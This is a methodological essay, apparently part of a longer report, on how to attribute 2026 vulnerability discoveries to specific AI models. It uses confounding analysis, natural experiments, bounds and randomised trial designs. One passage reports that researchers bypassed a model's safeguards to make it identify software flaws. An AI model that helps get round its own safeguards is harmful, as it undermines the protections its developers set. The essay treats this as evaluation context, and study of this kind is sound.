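We can get n and the sum a + b + c from the records, but not the separate values of a, b and c. If firms find 30 more flaws a month after adopting both tools, all four rows below fit that result equally well.

| Mythos alone (a) | Rival alone (b) | Interaction (c) | Both together | Marginal uplift of Mythos (a + c) |
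|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 25 | 25 | −20 | 30 | 5 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The last column shows what a firm would lose by cancelling Mythos Preview and keeping the rival. Data from more firms or more months would estimate the 30 more precisely, but the last column could still be anything from 0 to 30. Adjusting for each firm's usual level and each month's general level, as Mosk does, doesn't narrow that range either, because the two indicators stay identical.

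### When adoption overlaps only partly

Suppose that 195 of 400 firms use both tools and 195 use neither. Five use only Mythos Preview, and five use only the rival. The correlation between the two indicators is 0.95. To estimate the marginal uplift of Mythos Preview, an analyst compares the 195 firms that have both tools with the five that have only the rival. If the firms' counts have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of that comparison is

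20 × √(1/195 + 1/5) = 9.1

With 100 firms in each of the four groups, the standard error would be 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 2.8, which is 3.2 times smaller. The general formula, in which a correlation of ρ multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − ρ²), gives the same factor.

| Correlation between the indicators | Standard error multiplied by | Firms needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
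| 0.5 | 1.2 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1,111 |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 4,103 |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 20,101 |
| 1 | No estimate possible | No number is enough |

With a standard error of 9.1, the 95% confidence interval extends about 18 flaws on either side of the estimate, so the study would probably not detect an uplift of ten flaws a month.

More records from the same firms help less than a few more firms that use only the rival. Suppose the standard deviation of 20 combines lasting differences between firms (16) with chance variation in each firm's records (12), since 16² + 12² = 20². Ten times as many records per firm would shrink the chance variation but not the lasting differences, so the standard error would fall only from 9.1 to 7.4. Adding five firms that use only the rival would instead reduce it to 6.5.

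A short interval between adoption dates doesn't help much either. Suppose all adopters start using Mythos Preview in April and the rival in May, and a study follows them for 12 months from October. After the analyst removes firm and month averages, the correlation between the two adoption indicators is 0.85, which nearly doubles the standard error. The indicators differ only in April, so the analyst can separate the tools' effects only by using flaws published that month, many of which were found before either tool arrived.

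### The 2026 calendar

Mosk gives the dates of the first three Claude Opus releases below and of the stages of Glasswing. Garrity links to Microsoft's post of 12 May on MDASH. The OpenAI dates come from IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), *Daybreak* (2026) and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) covers the events involving Anthropic's models from 9 June to 1 July.

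| Date in 2026 | Event | Days to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | About a month, too short |
| March | Launch partners are already using Mythos Preview | A few weeks, too short |
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | 9, too short |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 | 7, too short |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 14, too short |
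| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders | 4, too short |
| 11 May | OpenAI launches Daybreak, its security programme | 1, too short |
| 12 May | Microsoft announces MDASH | 7, too short |
| 19 May | IBM announces that it has joined Glasswing | 9, too short |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 | 5, too short |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | 7, too short |
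| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3, too short |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both | 10, too short |
| 22 June | OpenAI releases the full GPT-5.5-Cyber | 9, too short |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 40, long enough on paper |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber | |

"Too short" here means shorter than the typical wait between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it. At Glasswing firms, the median wait was 75 days before access and 22 days after. The full delay from discovery is longer because a firm has to confirm a flaw before reserving an identifier.

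An analyst can't correct for the wait between reservation and publication by shifting every date by the same amount, because the waits vary and became shorter just as the new tools arrived. A flaw reserved on 5 February with a 75-day wait becomes public on 21 April, and one reserved on 7 April with a 22-day wait becomes public on 29 April. The reservations are 61 days apart but the publications are only eight days apart, so flaws found with Opus 4.6 and with Mythos Preview can easily become public in the same month.

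The 40-day gap after 1 July is of limited use because it begins with the return of models that some customers had already used briefly, and flaws found in spring were still being published. The calendar also leaves out many releases, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Semgrep was testing by August. Chinese firms, which Mosk uses for comparison, also got new models when DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, one day after GPT-5.5, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June.

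Even a single name can cover two different tools. OpenAI trained the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security tasks and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The June version was much more capable, scoring 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. A study with one indicator for "uses GPT-5.5-Cyber" would average the effects of fewer refusals and greater ability.

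Membership overlapped as much as the dates did. IDM names eight launch partners for Daybreak: Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Oracle, Zscaler, Akamai and Fortinet. The first six also had Mythos Preview, so at most Akamai and Fortinet had only OpenAI's tools.

### What an instrument has to do

To separate the tools, an analyst needs something that changed the use of one tool but not the other. Economists call it an *instrument* if it affects the outcome only through that tool and is unrelated to how many flaws a firm would have found anyway. The random offer of access in the earlier example of 200 open-source projects is an instrument. It raised the average number of flaws found by two, and 40% of the projects with an offer used the model, which gave an estimate of 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 additional flaws per project that used it.

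Now suppose the offer also draws attention to security, and 20% of the projects with an offer start using a rival scanner because of it. If the model adds three flaws per user and the scanner adds four, the offer raises the average by 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2. The analyst sees the same increase of two flaws, divides by 0.4 again, and reports five instead of three. The estimate is wrong even though the offer was perfectly randomised, and nothing in 2026 was randomised that well.

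### Access at different dates

IBM is the best public case of staggered access. It joined Glasswing about two months after the launch partners began using Mythos Preview. IBM's disclosures barely changed in April and May, while Microsoft's and Google's rose. From June, IBM's grew about fivefold. That is the pattern one would expect if Mythos Preview caused the rise.

But IBM is also on OpenAI's 22 June list of Daybreak partners, and Opus 4.8 came out nine days after IBM joined Glasswing. Flaws that IBM found with public models in late April could have taken until June to appear. Because IBM had several new tools, its data alone cannot show how much any one of them added, however closely the dates match.

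The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June would be a much better sample. Comparing early and late joiners assumes that both groups' disclosures would have followed the same trend without access. That assumption fails if Anthropic first admitted the best-prepared organisations or those with the most exposed software. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic did not publish the names. Anthropic itself could compare organisations that applied in the same week but got access at different times for administrative reasons, such as a slow contract. Those delays would be a decent instrument for access, provided the organisations didn't start using another tool while they waited.

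### Rules about who may use a model

Anthropic's ban on Chinese firms is a poor instrument for Mythos Preview because those firms had no access to any leading American model. The ban also may not have fully held. According to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, the US government accused Anthropic of allowing China access to Mythos, and reports of unauthorised access had appeared soon after the launch. If some comparison firms used Mythos, the estimated effect is too small.

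heise reports that JPMorganChase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models because of Anthropic's terms of use, as Goldman Sachs had done. Each bank's Hong Kong staff could be compared with its London staff, who share the same employer, security rules and perhaps much of the same code. The two groups are far more alike than Microsoft and a router maker. The comparison assumes that the two offices' results would have moved in parallel without the cutoff, and it fails if Hong Kong passes its security work to London. It would estimate the effect of losing all Claude models, so it couldn't isolate the effect of Mythos. JPMorganChase published no vulnerabilities in Mosk's data, so the comparison would need the banks' own bug trackers instead of the CVE list.

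Another possible comparison is between applicants who narrowly passed OpenAI's vetting and applicants who narrowly failed it. This comparison assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, which one of the requirements makes doubtful. From 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have to protect their accounts against phishing, and people who already take such precautions may well be better at security work.

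### Prices, quotas and outages

A price change can serve as an instrument if it changes how much firms use a model and affects how many vulnerabilities they find only through that use. Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% below Mythos Preview. But the lower price came with a new model, so either could explain an increase in vulnerabilities found.

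The quota for Fable 5 changed in July without the release of a new model. Until 7 July, subscribers on several plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay with usage credits. Anthropic had announced the date a week earlier, so subscribers had good reason to rush their work through before the change. Fable 5 is also the wrong model for this purpose because its safeguards block many security requests. Anthropic's system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so some of the recorded "Fable 5 use" in security is actually use of Opus 4.8.

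Glasswing members had free credits, which presumably ran out on different dates. Comparing a firm's finds just before and after its credits ran out could be misleading, because the firms finding the most flaws would probably use up their credits first, so the date depends on the outcome.

Outages are better timed for measuring a tool's effect, because a server failure has little to do with how many flaws a customer is about to find. But comparing periods with and without the tool assumes that work missed during an outage is never made up. If engineers run the same scan the next morning, the number of flaws found falls on one day and rises on the next, and the monthly count doesn't change.

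### The June withdrawal

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access resumed on 1 July, though Anthropic was still working to expand Mythos 5 access among Glasswing partners.

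The order is useful as a natural experiment because it took effect immediately and had nothing to do with customers' workloads, so firms could neither prepare for it nor choose it. Its weakness is that both models firms lost were only three days old, and some firms still had an earlier version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would stay available. Several companies told Bloomberg that they still had the preview version, and Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed it.

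For most partners, the withdrawal meant going back from Mythos 5 to Mythos Preview, so it could at best measure the value of that upgrade, which Epoch AI considers modest on cyber benchmarks. The public went back from a model that refuses much security work to Opus 4.8 or a competitor.

Some members may have lost more. heise reports that one participant, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lost access after the order. Either ENISA had already moved to Mythos 5, or Anthropic cut off the preview for some foreign members despite its statement. If there were many such members, comparing them with American members that kept the preview would be the most direct test of Mythos Preview available in 2026. The comparison would work only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, and if the members that were cut off neither postponed their scans nor switched to GPT-5.5. An agency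 like ENISA also doesn't publish products whose flaws an analyst could count.

Users who lost Fable 5 had substitutes for at least some of the work. The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify several flaws. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, so Fable 5's marginal uplift over those models was close to zero for these flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that result because it wanted the order lifted. It also describes the flaws as simple, so the result is little evidence about harder ones.

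OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber on day ten of the withdrawal, along with an improved version of its Codex Security scanner. Switching to these tools would mask the effect of losing Mythos 5 in a firm's records, or even make it look like a gain.

Monthly CVE data could not show the effect of losing Mythos 5 for 19 days. If the 13 Glasswing firms publish 1,300 flaws a month, including 130 that Mythos 5 finds and Mythos Preview would miss, the loss would mean about 82 fewer finds. Spread over three months of publications, that is 27 fewer a month. Chance alone would move the monthly total by about 36, and Microsoft's patch count fell by 170 between July and August.

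CyberScoop counts 206 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's June update, released three days before the models were withdrawn, and 622 in its July update, released two weeks after the withdrawal ended. A careless analyst comparing periods with and without the models would attribute the threefold increase to their withdrawal.

### Bounds instead of an estimate

When the data can't determine the exact size of an effect, they may still rule out some sizes. In what economists call *partial identification*, the analyst states a few assumptions and reports every effect size consistent with them and the data.

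Suppose that without AI the 39,638 CVE records of January to October 2025 would have grown by 20%, to 47,566, in the same months of 2026. The actual number was 89,749, so the excess is 42,183, and by assumption it is the effect of AI as a whole, including the publicity. Another assumption about growth gives another excess:

| Growth without AI | Excess records | 2,290 records naming an AI finder, as a share | 230 CVEs on Anthropic's ledger, as a share |
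|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,111 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 42,183 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 30,292 | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10,473 | 21.9% | 2.2% |

The percentages in the 20% row describe credit for finding flaws. They don't show that AI tools caused at least 5% of the excess, or Anthropic's models at least 0.5%, because other people might have found some of the credited flaws by the end of October anyway.

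The more often other people find the same flaws, the more the credit overstates the uplift. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year. At that rate, about 217 of Anthropic's 230 flaws would still have been unknown a year later. But the estimate describes flaws that attackers kept secret and research done by people and older tools. The rate is probably much higher now that many people run similar models on the same popular code. At 50%, 115 flaws would still have been unknown, and if others would have found every flaw within the year, none would.

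The guaranteed minimum can even be negative, because reviewers who spend a month on one model's reports might have confirmed more flaws by spending it on another's. The ledger's figures are also not specific to Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview could also have contributed far more than 230 records, because the ledger omits what partners find in their own products. If every other model had been useless without the attention Mythos attracted, its effect could be close to all 42,183 records. Without stronger assumptions, the national and company records only show that the effect of Mythos is between slightly negative and about 42,000 records. That range is nearly useless for deciding on a subscription, but it shows that the rate at which others find the same flaws is worth measuring.

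### Better comparison groups

*Synthetic control* builds a comparison firm as a weighted average of several real ones, with weights chosen so that the average follows the treated firm's history before it gained access. It can be much better than a plain average when no single firm is a good match.

Microsoft is hard to match with a weighted average of other firms. It published about 100 flaws a month before April 2026, more than any of the 26 large non-Chinese firms in Mosk's data, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. An analyst could instead match growth relative to each firm's usual level, but this works only if large and small firms' disclosures tend to grow at similar rates.

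To separate the tools, the firms in the average must match Microsoft on history and must also have used Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the other tools as heavily as Microsoft did, but not Mythos Preview. Fortinet, Akamai and Intel are candidates, though any of them might have joined Glasswing in June without saying so. Intel said in May that it looked forward to working with OpenAI, but its disclosures fell from 26 a month before April to 18 from June to September, so an announced partnership doesn't necessarily raise the count.

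### Outcomes the model should not affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that a confound would change but the model could not. One example is the number of identifiers a firm publishes from those it reserved before it had Mythos Preview. If the firm suddenly publishes more of those too, it has probably changed its release policy. Mosk's similar check on flaws that had waited more than 90 days showed no such change.

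Mosk also compares types of flaw. Relative to Chinese firms, memory-safety flaws rose by about 90% and all other flaws by about 115%, a difference well within the margin of error. If AI caused the rise, one might expect memory-safety flaws to rise most, because AI finds them most easily, as a crash confirms them automatically. Mosk concludes that access helped with every type of flaw. That may be true, and years of fuzzing had perhaps left fewer memory-safety flaws to find. But new staff or a more open publication policy would also raise the counts for every type, so the even rise is weak evidence that a model caused it.

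A firm could build a better control group from its own code. Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on about fifty repositories. If the rest of its code got every other new tool but not Mythos, a rise there would reflect the other tools and the extra attention, and any further rise in the fifty would be the effect of Mythos. This comparison fails if Cloudflare chose the fifty because it expected more problems in them, or if its engineers applied what they learned there to the other code.

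### Usage logs and who has them

A 0-or-1 adoption indicator treats a firm that ran one scan the same as a firm that ran a thousand. Usage logs record the *dose*, such as the number of tokens each model used on each codebase each day. Two firms that adopted the same two tools in the same week may have used them very differently, and so may two teams in one firm. Measuring dose instead of adoption can therefore lower the correlation between the two tools from 1, which made their effects inseparable, to a level that allows separate estimates.

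The scale of use makes this worthwhile. By 22 June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. Those fixed findings number about 30 times the CVE records that named any AI finder in the first ten months of 2026. Many were probably in private code or never qualified for an identifier, but each is linked to a date, a codebase and a tool.

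Engineers use more tokens on code where they expect flaws, so heavy use can coincide with many flaws found even if the model adds little. Logs also have to record which model answered, since a request to Fable 5 can end up at Opus 4.8.

| Data | What it would help separate | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates on which each organisation applied for and received access | Effects of access from effects of early interest | Anthropic and OpenAI |
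| Tokens by model, codebase and day | One tool's effect from another's | Each supplier for its own models, and the customer for all of them |
| Date of each find, including repeats by other tools | New discoveries from flaws that others would have found | The vendor's bug tracker |
| Codebases given to each tool, and the reason | The tool's effect from the choice of target | The vendor's security team |

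The most useful data would be the vendor's bug tracker joined to its usage logs. The tracker records when each bug was found, which avoids the publication delay that makes the 2026 timeline unreliable, and its repeat finds give the rediscovery rate that the bounds depend on. Anthropic can't see how much a customer uses Codex Security, and OpenAI can't see how much the customer uses Mythos Preview, but Cisco or Palo Alto Networks can see both and could do this analysis without revealing where any unpatched flaw is.

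## Designing a trial that can credit one model

Cisco or Palo Alto Networks could learn much more from their own logs if they assigned models to codebases at random instead of letting engineers choose. On average, the models would then search equally buggy code and benefit equally from any other tool introduced that month.

The closest published study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), did not include Mythos Preview. It tested 24 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model. Each combination searched the same version of a production codebase twice. The code was public, but its flaws had not been published. After review, the searches had found 265 distinct vulnerabilities. Newer models did not always find more. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 65 per run, compared with 49.5 for Opus 4.8 and 76.5 for Opus 5. The study covered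 only one codebase, so the order may differ on others.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a foundation that supports open-source software wants to know what Mythos Preview adds over Opus 4.6. Before anyone runs a model, it writes down the estimand, the effect it wants to measure. This is the effect of searching a repository (a project's store of code) with Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.6, in the same harness, on the number of distinct vulnerabilities that reviewers confirm within 60 days. A firm that already has two scanners needs a different trial, in which it runs both scanners on every repository and adds the new model on a random half.

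Next the foundation chooses the repositories and fixes the list. Sorting them by programming language before the draw helps, because Cloudflare consistently saw more false positives in projects written in languages such as C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. The choice of repositories also limits which software the result applies to. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that models do best on software like their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably worst on industrial control systems and medical devices.

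The draw then assigns a model to each repository. If both models are to search every repository, it sets their order.

The trial keeps the harness, budget and staff the same for both models. A shared harness can still favour one model, as in XBOW's tests. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's runs with a minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80 vulnerabilities on average, and GLM-5.1, a model anyone can download, found 30.5. A more carefully engineered prompt raised GPT-5.5 to 86.5 and GLM-5.1 to 71.5, narrowing the gap from 49.5 to 15. A reasonable rule is to give each model equal hours of prompt tuning, on practice code outside the trial.

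Each model also needs more than one run per repository. In the same study, a single run found, on average, only 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two runs.

### Reviewing and counting the findings

Reviewers may take a report more seriously if they know it came from Mythos, so the foundation should remove the model's name from each report, put all reports into one format and mix them. Writing style can still reveal the model, so reviewers should also guess which model wrote each report. If they guess right far more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

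The competing models shouldn't screen their own findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde let models do this, then reviewed 1,232 of the reports the models had rejected and found that 680 were real. Many of these repeated a finding the model had kept, but even excluding repeats, the models rejected 455 real findings and kept 3,979. Some models were much stricter than others, and in a trial, a strict model would lose credit for flaws it had found.

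A separate AI judge can save a lot of work. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade eight models, including Opus 5.5 itself. Its verdicts on its own work differed from those of an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in only seven of 265 cases, with four higher and three lower. That is reassuring, although both judges come from Anthropic and could share a bias.

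The judge gave credit only for a correct explanation of the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in the right file. Matching reports by file name would have counted these misses as finds.

Reviewers remove duplicates by underlying cause, so one missing check that leads to five crashes counts as one flaw. If both models find a flaw, reviewers credit it to each and mark it as shared. Reviewers should also rate severity, still without knowing which model found the flaw. Help Net Security describes a check of 27 Mythos findings in which the model's severity rating was wrong for 14, and too high for 13 of those.

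The main outcome is the number of distinct flaws that a maintainer or an independent reviewer confirms. Reports that nobody had time to check should be counted separately, since counting them as false would penalise the model that wrote more of them. If time is short, reviewers can check a random sample of each model's reports.

The foundation then publishes everything, including false alarms, crashed runs and costs. Schneier on Security argues that without the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output, readers cannot tell whether the published examples are typical.

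### How many repositories a trial needs

Suppose the old model finds four confirmed flaws per repository on average and the new one finds six. If chance were the only source of variation, the variance of these counts would equal their mean. Real projects differ in size and quality, so a common choice is the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

mean + dispersion × mean²

With a mean of 4 and a dispersion of 1, the variance is 4 + 16 = 20, and a fifth of the repositories yield no flaws at all. If each repository gets only one model, the number of repositories needed per model is about

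n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/4 + 1/6 + 2 × 1) / (log 1.5)² = 7.85 × 2.417 / 0.164 ≈ 115

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% test, which gives a false positive one time in twenty when the models are equal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Log 1.5 is the gap between four and six on a logarithmic scale. Most of the 2.417 comes from the dispersion, so the trial needs 230 repositories mainly because projects differ so much.

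Pairing the models, so that both search identical copies of a repository, removes much of that variation because an unusually buggy project raises both counts. If s is the share of the dispersion that affects both models alike, the term 2 × 1 becomes 2 × (1 − s).

| Share of dispersion common to both models (s) | Repositories | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, no pairing | 230 | 230 |
| 0 | 115 | 230 |
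| 0.5 | 68 | 136 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 78 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |

A small pilot would give a rough estimate of s. The number of repositories needed depends just as much on the size of the difference. If the new model finds five flaws per repository rather than six, separate groups need about 386 repositories each, and a paired trial with s = 0.8 needs 134 instead of 39.

Data from the study by Yang and colleagues show how much more precise a comparison becomes with pairing. On the same 265 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 flaws and its predecessor GPT-5.6 sol found 148. The newer model caught 58 that the older one missed, and missed four that the older one caught. The standard error of the difference of 54 was about 7.1, compared with about 10.6 if each model had done a separate set of 265 tasks.

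### Four designs

| Design | What it identifies | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel groups: each repository gets one model | The average difference between the models on current code | High: 230 repositories in the example | Projects vary, so small trials are imprecise |
| Crossover: each repository gets one model, then the other | The same difference, with fewer repositories | Moderate, but it takes two rounds | The second model searches what the first left behind |
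| Staggered random rollout: a draw decides which organisations get access first | The effect of offering access on an organisation's results | High: some organisations wait | The comparison ends once everyone has access |
| Rerun: both models search old code from before the fixes | The difference on past code | Low: computing and review | The models may have seen the fixes in training |

Reviewing the reports costs more than running the searches. One GPT-5.5 run cost Galea Curmi and Wilde about $108. At $100 a search, 230 searches would cost $23,000 and 78 would cost $7,800, though searches with Mythos Preview would cost more. If each search produces ten reports and each report takes an hour to check, reviewers would need 2,300 hours for 230 searches and 780 hours for 78.

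The crossover has a *depletion* problem. Suppose tools A and B from the earlier example, which find 300 and 240 flaws alone, search many similar programs. A goes first on half of the programs and B on the other half, and maintainers fix every flaw the first tool finds before the second tool searches. The results are then the Shapley averages from that example, 210 for A and 150 for B. The difference of 60 is correct, because each tool loses the shared flaws equally often. But A now appears to find 40% more flaws than B, when alone it finds 25% more.

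An analyst of a crossover should therefore report the difference in flaws, not the ratio. Even the difference can be wrong if staff learn where to look while using the first model and apply that knowledge with the second. The size of the depletion is also hard to predict. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Searching identical copies in the same week avoids the problem, so a crossover makes sense only when staff have to work with each model for months.

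Anthropic had a good opportunity for a staggered random rollout when it expanded Glasswing in June. It could have drawn lots among the 150 or so new organisations, admitting 75 in June and 75 in September. Comparing the flaws each group found from June to August would have measured the combined effect of the offer and the credits and attention that came with it. To isolate the model's effect, Anthropic could have given the waiting group the same credits, harness and training, but with Opus 4.8. The two groups could still have affected each other, for example if an early member fixed a flaw in open-source code that a waiting member also used.

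Reruns are the cheapest design and the easiest to repeat. Each task in the study by Yang and colleagues is a real code change that introduced a vulnerability into a project such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The models were given the change and the surrounding code but not the later fix. GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol ran in the same harness at the same reasoning setting, so the 54 extra vulnerabilities that GPT-6 sol found are fairly good evidence that it is the better model for this task. GPT-6 sol also wrote 15,700 tokens per task, compared with 9,300 for GPT-5.6 sol, and some of the gain may come from the longer output. At current prices, GPT-6 sol still cost less per task, $0.60 compared with $0.74.

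The choice of test flaws can determine a rerun's result in advance. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on flaws that Anthropic had published as Mythos finds, and concluded that the key abilities were already public. Such a test can show how many of Mythos's finds other models would catch, but not which flaws they would find and Mythos would miss, because Mythos found every flaw in the set.

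### When the fixes are in the training data

If a model was trained on curl 8.21.0, it may detect that version 8.20.0 lacks a check without working out why the check matters. It may also recall the advisory. This *contamination* usually favours the newer model because its training data run to a later date.

Suppose a rerun uses 100 old flaws. Sixty became public between the old model's training cutoff and the new model's, and 40 became public after both.

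| | 60 flaws the new model may have seen | 40 flaws neither model has seen | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| New model | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Gain | 100% | 25% | 70% |

On all 100 flaws the new model looks 70% better, but on the 40 clean ones it is only 25% better. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a set of known flaws in Java programs, includes a tool that makes this split for each model, and its users are expected to report both the full and clean scores.

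Yang and colleagues removed each project's change history and blocked web access, so a model could not look up the fix, but it could still reproduce one from its training data. They also compared five models' performance on flaws fixed before and after each model's training cutoff. Four did several points worse on the later flaws and one did slightly better, but all the differences could be due to chance. Contamination was therefore probably not large in that study, though a modest effect remains possible.

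Unpublished flaws are safer to test on. A vendor could use bugs from its private tracker, and Galea Curmi and Wilde used a codebase whose flaws were still secret. Their models might have read the code in training, but not a description of its flaws.

### Estimating the flaws that neither model found

A trial that records which flaws both tools found can also estimate how many remain. In the example of tools A and B, the estimated total is 300 × 240 / 180 = 400 flaws, including 40 that neither tool found. This *capture-recapture* estimate assumes that B is as likely to find a flaw that A missed as one that A found.

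Now suppose the program has 200 more flaws that arise only when two of its components interact. Both tools read one component at a time, so neither finds any of these flaws. The counts stay at 300, 240 and 180, and the estimate stays at 400, although the program has 600 flaws and 240 of them remain undiscovered.

Results from the two GPT models show how large this error can be, because the test set is known to contain 265 flaws. One model found 202 and the other found 148, with 144 in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 202 × 148 / 144 ≈ 208 flaws in total. The two models found 206 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about two flaws, but they actually missed 59.

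Models from different developers also share blind spots. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight, based on their individual miss rates, would have been 0.05. Combining a model with a fuzzer or a human auditor should reduce the problem, but tools that specialise in different kinds of flaw can cause the opposite error, because their findings overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high.

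### Lessons from trials of AI coding tools

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI coding tools for several years, and the problems they met are useful warnings. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. AI made the developers 19% slower (95% interval 2% to 39%), though they afterwards thought it had made them 20% faster. Staff impressions are therefore a poor substitute for a measured outcome, including those of Glasswing partners who say they find bugs ten times as fast.

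METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the first group and 4% less for the second, though both intervals include zero. METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) assumes deliberately high speedups for the missing tasks and developers and estimates an overall speedup of 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data.

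METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would stop them from withholding tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise.

A bug-finding trial can avoid much of this because it assigns repositories rather than people, who can refuse. A vendor could still hold back its most important code, or skip searches with the older model. The remedy is to settle the list of repositories before random assignment and include every one in the analysis, whether or not the search took place.

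Large trials can be imprecise too. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from experiments on GitHub's Copilot assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 developers, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves and gave some engineers the tool before the rest, which is the staggered design Anthropic could have used.

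In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide a rare comparison of observational and randomised estimates. They matched developers who adopted Copilot in 2022 with similar developers from a year earlier and found 36% more commits, which are saved changes to code. They consider this consistent with the 26% from the experiments. The agreement is encouraging but a weak test of the method, because the outcomes and the developers differ and the experiments are so imprecise that the observational figure could be anywhere from 11 points too low to 31 points too high.

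In the same study, coding agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% and commits by 109%, but software releases by only 20%. A bug-finding trial that counted only suspected flaws could similarly exaggerate a model's effect, so it should also count confirmed and fixed ones.

Observational studies disagree about whether a new model adds anything. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among the earliest users of Anthropic's Claude Code rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company's developers through three releases of leading models and found no clearly larger gain after any of them. Both findings could be right for the people studied, or something else may have changed around the time of the releases.

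In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), Microsoft's Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill note that a company could run a randomised trial of a new model version, and that this would measure only the marginal improvement. That is the right quantity for crediting one model. They rejected a randomised trial of Copilot as a whole because taking an established tool away from engineers would disrupt their work.

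### Urgent fixes, new models and changing organisations

Trials can delay urgent fixes. A rerun on old code delays nothing, and in a paired trial maintainers can get each finding as soon as a reviewer confirms it, with the model's name still hidden. A staggered rollout does cause delays. If access helps each organisation find ten more serious flaws in three months, making 75 organisations wait that long leaves up to 750 flaws unfixed in the meantime. The trial adds much less delay when there is already a queue for another reason. Most of Anthropic's candidate flaws were waiting for human review anyway, so the company could have chosen at random which projects to help first.

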